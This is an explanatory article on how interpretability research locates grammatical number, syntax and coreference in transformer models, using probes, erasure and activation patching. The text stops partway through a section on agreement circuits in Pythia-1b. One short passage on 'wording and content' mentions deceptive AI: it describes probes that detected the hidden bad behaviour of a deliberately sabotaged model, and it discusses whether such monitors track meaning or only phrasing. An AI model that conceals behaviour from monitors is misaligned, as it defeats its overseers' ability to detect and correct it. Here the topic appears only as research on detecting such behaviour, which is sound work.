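# How interpretability research finds grammar, entity and pronoun features in transformer language models

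## The residual stream, features and circuits

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use this architecture. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the model needs the information that the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find where in the network such information is located and what the network does with it. They look for grammatical information, such as number and tense, and for information about who or what a text is discussing.

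### From tokens to a prediction

The model first divides the text into tokens, which are whole words where the words are common and fragments where they are rare. Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, in which "The" is number 510 (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). Its tokenizer does not split off grammatical endings, so "key" and "keys" are separate entries, and the model has to learn from its training text that one is the plural of the other.

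Each token number selects a vector, the embedding, which has 512 numbers in Pythia-70m and 2,048 in the larger Pythia-1b. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, 6 layers in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

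$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

so that the vector after any layer is the embedding plus the sum of all updates so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which analysts can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. There is one stream per token position. The stream does no processing of its own; attention heads and MLPs take their input from it and add their output to it, and whatever a component has added stays there unless a later one cancels it. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask how much each single component contributed to the final vector, and most of the methods below depend on that.

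The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each output of the non-linear function is the activation of one neuron, and Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons per layer. The MLP at "cabinet" has no access to the stream at "keys", so it cannot get the subject's grammatical number from there.

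Attention is the only point where information crosses from one token's stream to another's. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. ("Key" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with the keys of the example.) The head compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key vector at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and writes a weighted sum of the values into the stream at $t$:

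$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The sum runs only leftward, so the stream at "cabinet" can receive information from "keys", but not the reverse. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and key vectors determine where a head copies from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies. Researchers can study the two separately.

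At the last position, here "cabinet", the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each vocabulary token's output vector. These dot products are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. "Are" becomes likely when the final vector points in a direction similar to the output vector of "are".

### Features as directions

Nothing labels the 2,048 numbers of a residual-stream vector. Researchers mostly work from the idea that a property of the text, such as "this noun is plural", corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. The idea comes partly from older word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", and where researchers also found a singular–plural direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it as a sum:

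$$h \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of a feature and $x_i$ says how strongly the feature is active. A later component can read a feature by taking a dot product and write one by adding a multiple of its direction. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation and not as a law, since researchers have also found features that lie on curves or spread over several dimensions.

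A space of 2,048 dimensions can have only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features along directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that a dot product with one direction also picks up a little of the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why storing more features than dimensions can be useful, using the smallest case, three features in two dimensions. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative readings to zero removes the interference completely. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as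 only 1/2. If all three are equally active, they cancel to a zero vector, and no method can distinguish that state from one in which nothing is active. The arrangement therefore works as long as features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw small trained networks behave this way. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features when all were constantly active, and stored more when each was rare.

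It is less settled whether large language models also use superposition, representing more features than their vectors have dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of features that researchers have extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose vectors have far fewer dimensions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

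*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Superposition would explain them, because if there are more features than neurons, each neuron must take part in several. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features lie at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. The training objective can also produce polysemantic neurons. In an example from the same paper, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction error is about 0.8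 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the neuron that is harder to interpret. Whatever the cause, the activity of one neuron is often a poor guide to what the text contains, so researchers now look for directions instead.

### The three jobs of an agreement circuit

Agreement is the rule that one word must match another in some grammatical property. In the example, the verb must match its subject in number. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, divide the model's task into three parts: registering the subject's number, carrying it to the position where the model makes its prediction, and favouring the verb form that fits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, and a sub-circuit is a small set that performs one function within a larger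 computation. Yao and colleagues measured a sub-circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b.

Solinsky and Pakhomov propose a plausible route as a hypothesis to test. The embedding of "keys" probably contains a plural feature, since the word is plural in almost any context. ("Deer" is harder because only the preceding word shows its number, as in "one deer".) In some later layer, a head at "cabinet" has a query that matches the key vector at "keys". The match has to depend on the noun's role as subject rather than its closeness, or the head would copy the singular feature of "cabinet". The head's output matrix then turns "plural noun" into something like "a plural verb comes next", a direction that overlaps with the output vectors of "are", "have" and "do". MLP neurons along the way may strengthen the signal. On this account, the vector for "plural" changes from stage to stage, so a direction that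 a researcher finds at "keys" in an early layer may not mean anything at "cabinet" in a late one.

Number is also easy to confuse with tense and aspect. Tense places an event in time ("the keys are here", "the keys were here"). Aspect concerns how the event unfolds. The progressive "are rusting" presents it as under way, and the perfect "have rusted" presents it as complete. Because "are" can begin a progressive, a component that makes "are" more likely may be marking aspect rather than number. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore warn against studying agreement with a single pair such as "is" and "are", and average over many verbs.

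Other relations reach across sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing. They were on the hook", the pronoun "they" and the phrase "the keys to the cabinet" refer to the same things. This is called coreference, and the earlier phrase is the pronoun's antecedent. An antecedent can also join several nouns. After "John and Mary came to the shop", "they" refers to the pair. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) discusses a different case, "Mary and her dog came to the shop", after which people find it easier to continue with "she". Interpretability researchers use "binding" to mean keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. From "The keys are brass and the cabinet is oak", a model must retain which material goes with which object, as well as the four items keys, cabinet, brass and oak.

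### Reading activations and changing them

Most experiments start from a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property under study. For example, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. To measure which verb the model prefers, researchers take the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. A difference of 3 therefore means that "are" is about twenty times as likely as "is". Researchers need both texts because a model that always preferred "is" would be right about "key" without having learned agreement.

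A probe is a small classifier, often just one weight vector, that researchers train on activations to predict a property. They might collect residual-stream vectors at the subject noun from thousands of sentences, label each one singular or plural, and test the classifier on nouns that were not in the training data. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m have any effect on the verb. The classifier may also have learned something that only correlates with the property in the training sentences. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that results depend on the design of the probe and that a probe can find only properties someone thought to label.

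Low accuracy also proves little. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rare features that share one dimension but point in opposite directions. A simple non-linear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance.

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. One such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the contribution to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value for the network, so many researchers substitute the component's average over a set of texts. If the set contains equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the average favours neither. The average can still be a value that never occurs in the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that this happens when activations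 lie on a circle, because their mean is the centre.

Activation patching swaps one value for another that does occur. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as three passes through the model. For the cabinet sentence:

1. Run "The key to the cabinet" and save the activations.
2. Run "The keys to the cabinet" and note the logit difference.
3. Run "The keys to the cabinet" again, but replace one activation, say the output of one head at "cabinet", with the saved one.

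If the preference moves from "are" towards "is", that output carried the subject's grammatical number. Repeating the swap for every layer and position shows where the number is carried at each stage. A swap at "keys" should matter in early layers and stop mattering once heads have copied the number to "cabinet", where a swap should start to matter only after that copying.

Yao and colleagues express the effects of the two interventions as percentages. Necessity is the share of the logit difference that an ablation removes. Sufficiency is the share of the gap between the two sentences' logit differences that a swap closes. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for "keys" and −3 for "key". If ablating a head lowers the difference from 3 to 1, the head is (3 − 1)/3, or 67 per cent, necessary. If swapping in the head's output from the "key" run lowers it from 3 to −1.5, the head is (3 + 1.5)/(3 +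 3), or 75 per cent, sufficient.

A swap reveals only what differs between the two texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Colosseum is in". Swapping with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while swapping with the same sentence in Italian locates those that handle the language. Similarly, replacing "keys" with "key" traces number, whereas replacing "keys" with "locks" would trace the noun's identity and miss the number circuit. Both kinds of intervention can also miss components. When researchers disable a head, other heads sometimes compensate, so ablation makes the disabled head look less important than it is. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. If two components have to act together, swapping in only one of them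 may change nothing.

Path patching measures a component's effect along one route through the model. Suppose a head at "cabinet" affects the choice of verb. It might raise the probability of "are" directly or through MLP neurons in later layers. To measure the direct effect, researchers replace the head's output but hold all later components at their values from the original run. If the preference for "are" remains, the head's influence must run through those later components.

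Steering is the bluntest intervention. Researchers add a multiple of some vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Researchers could set $v$ to the average activation on plural subjects minus the average on singular ones, add $\alpha v$ while the model processes "The key to the cabinet", and check whether "are" follows. If it does, this shows that later components respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without the intervention, because a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that never occur on ordinary text. Also, as Barez and colleagues note, a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of the ways the model represents that behaviour, or only part of the representation.

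### Wording and content

Researchers also want to use such readings for oversight, for instance to flag deception that does not show in a model's answers. For this, they need to know whether a feature tracks a text's meaning or its form (grammar, wording and layout). "The keys to the cabinet are missing" means nearly the same as "Nobody can find the keys to the cabinet", but adding "not" before "missing" reverses the meaning and leaves the other words unchanged. If the examples of deception in a probe's training data share a turn of phrase, the probe may flag honest text that uses it and miss deception that is worded differently.

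A feature can be useful for detection even if the model does not use it. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that detected the hidden bad behaviour of a deliberately sabotaged model with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Correcting a model, however, requires finding the features that drive its behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features best aligned with it need not be the ones that drive the model's answers, so suppressing them might not change the model's behaviour.

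## Reading grammar from activations with probes

A probe needs only labelled sentences and the activations they produce, so it is a cheap way to look for grammar inside a model. A linear probe for grammatical number consists of a weight vector $\theta$ and a constant $b$. From the residual-stream vector $h$ at a noun in one layer, it computes the probability that the noun is singular:

$$p(\text{singular} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

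Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training starts from arbitrary values of $\theta$ and $b$ and adjusts them in small steps to make the correct labels more probable, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The trained probe divides activation space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\theta$. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, the probe has one weight vector per value, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label, and repeats the procedure for each layer.

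Researchers also use probes to read the situation a text describes, such as which box holds which object, but much of the debate over how to interpret a probe's accuracy has been about grammar.

### Trees as distances

Grammatical number belongs to a single word, so a probe can look for it in a single vector. Syntax also relates words to one another. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", "keys" depends on "are", "to" on "keys", and "cabinet" on "to". The tree links "are" directly to "keys", the noun it must agree with, even though "cabinet" is closer in the sentence.

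Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's word vectors contain the whole tree. They studied ELMo, which is a recurrent network and not a transformer, and BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words and can attend to words on both sides of the gap. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps every word vector into a new space. The squared distance between two words there is

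$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top} \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ so that this quantity is as close as possible to the number of edges between the two words in a tree from a hand-parsed corpus. The same $B$ must be used for all pairs of words in all sentences.

For the cabinet sentence without its articles and "here", three dimensions are enough for a perfect fit:

| Word | Words away from "are" | Edges away from "are" | Position after the map |
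|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| keys | 4 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| to | 3 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| cabinet | 1 | 3 | (1, 1, 1) |

The squared distance between "keys" and "cabinet" is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, matching the two edges between them in the tree. The researcher recovers the tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Here it consists of the three pairs at distance 1.

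Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones and left the reason open. The reason may be geometric. In the full sentence, "keys" has three neighbours in the tree ("The", "to" and "are"), each one edge from "keys" and two edges from one another. To match these counts with plain distances, every pair of neighbours would have to lie on opposite sides of "keys", which is impossible with three points. Squared distances can match them if the lines from "keys" to its neighbours are at right angles, because the squared distance between any two neighbours is then 1 + 1 = 2.

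On newspaper text, the probe recovered 82.5 per cent of the edges from the 15th layer of BERT-large and 77.0 per cent from ELMo's first layer. A baseline that links each word to the next recovered 48.9 per cent. The probe recovered 59.8 per cent from a randomly initialised network not trained to combine words in context, so some of the score comes from word identity and position. BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions, but accuracy stopped rising once the probe mapped them to a space of 64 or 128. A second probe, which matched the squared length of a word's vector to the word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence 90 per cent of the time at its best layer.

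Hewitt's explainer, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows the trees a probe recovers from BERT for a few sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees contain mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together, even when the verb has the wrong number. The probe is therefore probably not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. However, there are only a handful of examples, and BERT's input included the verb.

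The distances also do not show the type of relation between two words or which word depends on the other. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extended the method with a "polar probe" that predicts both.

### Which relations a probe recovers

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 grammatical relations separately, because an overall score can't show whether a model represents all of them fairly well or some very well and others hardly at all. They trained structural probes at successive points in the residual stream of BERT-base and four other transformers, and calculated the share of each relation's edges that the probe recovered.

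The probe did much better on some grammatical links than on others. It did best on fixed expressions such as "as well as" and on the link between a passive auxiliary and its verb ("were" and "stolen" in "The keys were stolen"). It did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "rusted" and "used" in "The keys rusted because nobody used them". Frequency does not explain the gap, because adverbial clauses like this one are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries.

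Two other factors explain most of it. One is linear distance, the number of words from one end of the link to the other. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that accuracy falls with distance, without separating the relations. The other is how varied the heads are, the head being the word that the other one depends on. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

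$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often word $x$ is the head and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words' embeddings, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has two equally common heads. If they are unrelated, the entropy is 1 bit, as usual. If their similarity is 0.8, it is only $-\log_2(0.5 + 0.4)$, or 0.15 bits, because the two count almost as one word.

A regression over the 42 relations in BERT-base gave

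$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.045 - 0.082\,H - 0.252\,\overline{\ln \delta} + 0.163\,\mathrm{sd}(\ln \delta)$$

with $\delta$ the linear distance. Doubling all of a relation's distances thus lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and an extra bit of head entropy lowers it by 8. The last term is positive because, for a given average, a relation with more spread-out distances also has more short links, which are easy. The three predictors account for 74 per cent of the variance between relations. The variety of the dependent words had no comparable effect. In the other four models, which include GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-J-6B, all three coefficients had the same signs, and the predictors explained between 61 and 75 per cent.

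Vigneaux and colleagues also ran the analysis on a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled word order. The probe recovered at most 9 per cent of edges from this model, compared with 81.5 per cent from BERT-base, and distance no longer had an effect. The pattern therefore depends on what a model has learned from word order and is not an artefact of the corpus or the scoring.

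Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the entropy result as a sign of limited abstraction, since a fully abstract relation between a verb and its object would not depend on which verbs occur. That may be right, but one linear map has to fit all the heads at once, so a low score could reflect the limits of the map rather than of the model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the models use the encoding the probe detects. They also trained only one probe per point, and only on English.

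### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

The first main objection to probing is that a probe is itself a trained model. If the vectors identify each word, a flexible enough probe can learn from its labels that "keys" is a plural noun, whether or not the language model represents "plural noun". *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) raises this objection for probes that predict syntax trees, and describes the difference between a syntactic probe and a parser as mainly one of the researcher's intent.

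In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, which used 45 tags, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the tags at random and kept it the same in every context, so "keys" might always be tag 12. A probe can predict these random tags only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

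On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Because this larger probe could memorise so much, its extra tenth of a point on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

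The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although it is labeled singular in the corpus. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe was combining two cues, that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name, into a category the probe itself had learned.

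Selectivity also changes comparisons between layers. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), and earlier researchers had seen a similar difference. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the probe scored higher on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned probes with a hidden layer for selectivity, those probes predicted which word each word depends on more accurately than linear probes did, so linear probes seem to miss some information about trees. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same parameterization but was trained to get only the final tree right, rather than every distance between words. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the edges in English.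 A probe's score therefore depends on its design and training objective as well as on the model.

### Erasing what a probe can read

Control tasks do not address the second objection, that the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model's predictions got worse.

They first train a linear probe for the property and then delete the direction it relies on. For a probe with weight vector $\theta$, the new vector is

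$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that direction gives $h'$ = (0, 4). One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the altered vectors, delete its direction too, and continue until a linear probe does no better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

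Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They conclude that the model uses the property only if erasing it does more damage than erasing the random directions. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions. The model predicts a word correctly about 94 per cent of the time when that word is visible in the input. All figures below except the number of directions are percentages.

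| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

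The probe identifies phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59 per cent that guessing would give, but BERT predicts words slightly better when this information is erased from its activations. BERT may have already used this information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed word prediction.

There is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, because erasing it does much more harm than removing random dimensions. The evidence for dependency labels is weak. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and almost any removal on that scale ruins the model. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words masked, erasing the labels and removing random dimensions both left an accuracy of 4.7 per cent, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

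Because word prediction draws on many kinds of information, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that a model can solve only by using grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the form that agrees with the subject than to the other form. Linear probes could read number almost perfectly from the activations for nouns and verbs in every layer. Erasing number from the activations made BERT worse at agreement, so BERT relies on a linear encoding of number.

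A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was also close to perfect, which looks like evidence for one shared plural direction. The erasure experiments showed otherwise. BERT uses separate subspaces for the number of nouns and the number of verbs, so the shared direction that the probe found is not the one that the model relies on. This fits the expectation that "plural noun" turns into something like "plural verb" on the way to the prediction. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between the 3rd and 8th of BERT's 12 layers. Most of the information reached the verb indirectly, through other words in the sentence, and a search for one head that copies number straight from subject to verb would miss that route. (BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the path may differ in models that only look leftward.)

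These conclusions depend on how cleanly the erasure works. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that iterative nullspace projection also makes random changes to the vectors. Mean projection and LEACE are more targeted. Mean projection removes the direction that separates the average vectors of the classes, and LEACE fits a transformation that erases everything a linear probe could read about the classes while changing the vectors as little as possible. Researchers also erase information from whole-sentence vectors to separate form from meaning.

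Researchers can also reverse a property instead of erasing it. Subtracting a vector's component along the number direction once removes it, and subtracting it twice reverses its sign, which changes singular to plural. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) applied this method to BERT's choice between "is" and "are". Reversal is a stricter test than erasure because general damage to the vector might make the model worse at agreement but would not make it consistently pick the opposite verb form.

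### When decoding and ablation disagree

Erasure can itself mislead. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a toy one-layer transformer to compute the remainder of $a^2 + b$ after division by 113. The task requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Yet a linear probe read $b^2$ from the activations with 100 per cent accuracy, and erasing $b^2$ with LEACE lowered the model's accuracy, so both results wrongly suggested that the model uses $b^2$. Because $b$ determines $b^2$, the probe can work out $b^2$ from the information about $b$, and erasing $b^2$ damages that information. The same problem arises in grammar when a word's identity determines its grammatical number, as with "keys", which is always plural.

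Their alternative, circuit probing, searches for the part of the network that computes a property. It leaves the weights unchanged and learns an on-off mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block. The training objective rewards masks under which the block's outputs form separate clusters for singular and plural subjects, and penalises large masks. To test a mask, Lepori and colleagues take one random output from each class and check whether new outputs lie closer to the one from their own class. They then switch off only the selected neurons and observe how the model's behaviour changes. On the toy task, circuit probing found $a^2$ and scored 55 per cent for $b^2$, where chance was 50 per cent.

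They then tested two versions of GPT-2 on sentence openings such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", comparing the logits of "is" and "are". In GPT-2 Small, switching off a set of neurons in layer 6's attention block made agreement much worse, while switching off random sets of the same size did not. Agreement also got worse in sentences with two distracting nouns, which had not been used to find the neurons. The same block also contained a circuit for matching "themselves" or "herself" to the right noun, which shared few neurons with the agreement circuit.

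In GPT-2 Medium, as in the smaller model, linear probes read the subject's number perfectly from early layers to the last. But Lepori and colleagues found that, unlike in the smaller model, switching off any single circuit did not substantially reduce agreement. It caused only small drops, at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18.

GPT-2 Medium does use grammatical number. In both models, Lepori and colleagues found neurons in the earliest MLPs that register whether a noun is singular or plural, and switching those neurons off reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance. In the larger model, however, they could not find a single place where the subject's number reaches the verb. They suggest that several blocks do this redundantly, so the others suffice when one is removed, and they warn that circuit probing can show that a computation exists but not that it is absent. The linear probes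 don't settle the question, because they score perfectly both in the model where one block matters and in the model where no single block does. To trace number through several blocks, researchers need interventions that follow it from one component to the next, like those Yao and colleagues used for the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b.

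## Swapping activations between matched sentences: subject–verb agreement

Activation patching between minimal pairs can trace the subject's number from one component to the next. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied it to one neuron at a time, mainly in GPT-2. The paper's method, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate cause. Here the treatment is changing the subject noun from singular to plural or back, and the intermediate causes are neurons.

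Let $y$ be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one, with the original noun deciding which is which. The total effect is the relative change in $y$ when the noun changes:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y(\text{noun changed})}{y(\text{original noun})} - 1$$

If a model gives the right verb 40 times the probability of the wrong one after "key" and 50 times after "keys", changing the noun from "key" to "keys" moves $y$ from 1/40 to 50. The total effect is the relative change, 1,999. For a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers keep the original noun, patch only that neuron and compute the relative change in $y$ the same way.

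Total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject. They were higher with an adverb in between ("The kids gently admire") and lower with a phrase containing another noun ("The mother behind the cars approves"). When subject and verb were adjacent, the indirect effects of the strongest neurons grew from layer to layer. With even one word in between, they peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. The difference may be smaller than that suggests, because a model predicts the word after "keys" at the position of "keys", so no attention head has to bring the grammatical number over from an earlier word. They also found no consistent pattern among attention heads, so their results show which layers matter for number but not how the information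 gets from noun to verb.

### One direction for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced that step in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Their sentences put a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed...", and differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Patching the residual stream at the noun changed the verb in early layers, and patching it at the last word did so from layer 13 onwards. Most of the transfer to the last word ran through one attention head, L13H7 (layer 13, head 7, both counted from zero).

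In the same layer, MLP neuron 2069 contributes most to the choice of verb. Gemma's neurons can take large negative as well as positive values. When this neuron is positive, it promotes "are" and "were", and when it is negative, it promotes "is", "has" and "was". Its sign depends on the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream. L13H7's contribution to that dot product was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.

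Ferrando and Costa-jussà then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the outputs of L13H7. This direction separated singular from plural subjects in both English and Spanish, where the same head mattered most. Adding the English direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with a singular subject made the model predict a plural verb, and subtracting it when the subject was plural made the model predict a singular one. The other words among the model's top predictions hardly changed. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with a similar role, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully switched the number of the Spanish verb only for plural subjects.

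The steering result is good evidence that later components respond to the same direction in both languages, but it does not show that L13H7 takes the number directly from the noun. That head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, and in the middle layers "that" and the following verb had also received the subject's number. Lasri and colleagues found a similar indirect route in BERT. English and Spanish both mark number on nouns and verbs, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that more distant languages may differ.

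### The agreement gap, necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues mapped agreement in Pythia-1b down to individual neurons. They worked mainly with sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", which they generated from 16 subjects, 16 other nouns and six prepositions. They used 400 pairs to find components and a separate 192 to test them. They compared "is", "was" and "has" with "are", "were" and "have" as possible next words.

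In each pair, the base sentence $b$ is the one whose run they alter, and the source sentence $s$ supplies the new activations. Write $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ for the verbs that fit each subject. The agreement gap is the average log ratio of their probabilities:

$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}\right], \qquad G^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid s)}{p(\ell_s \mid s)}\right]$$

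A model that has learned agreement has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. For a component or set of components $C$, let $G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}$ be the gap on the base sentence after replacing $C$'s activations with their average, and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ the gap after replacing them with those from the source sentence. Then

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

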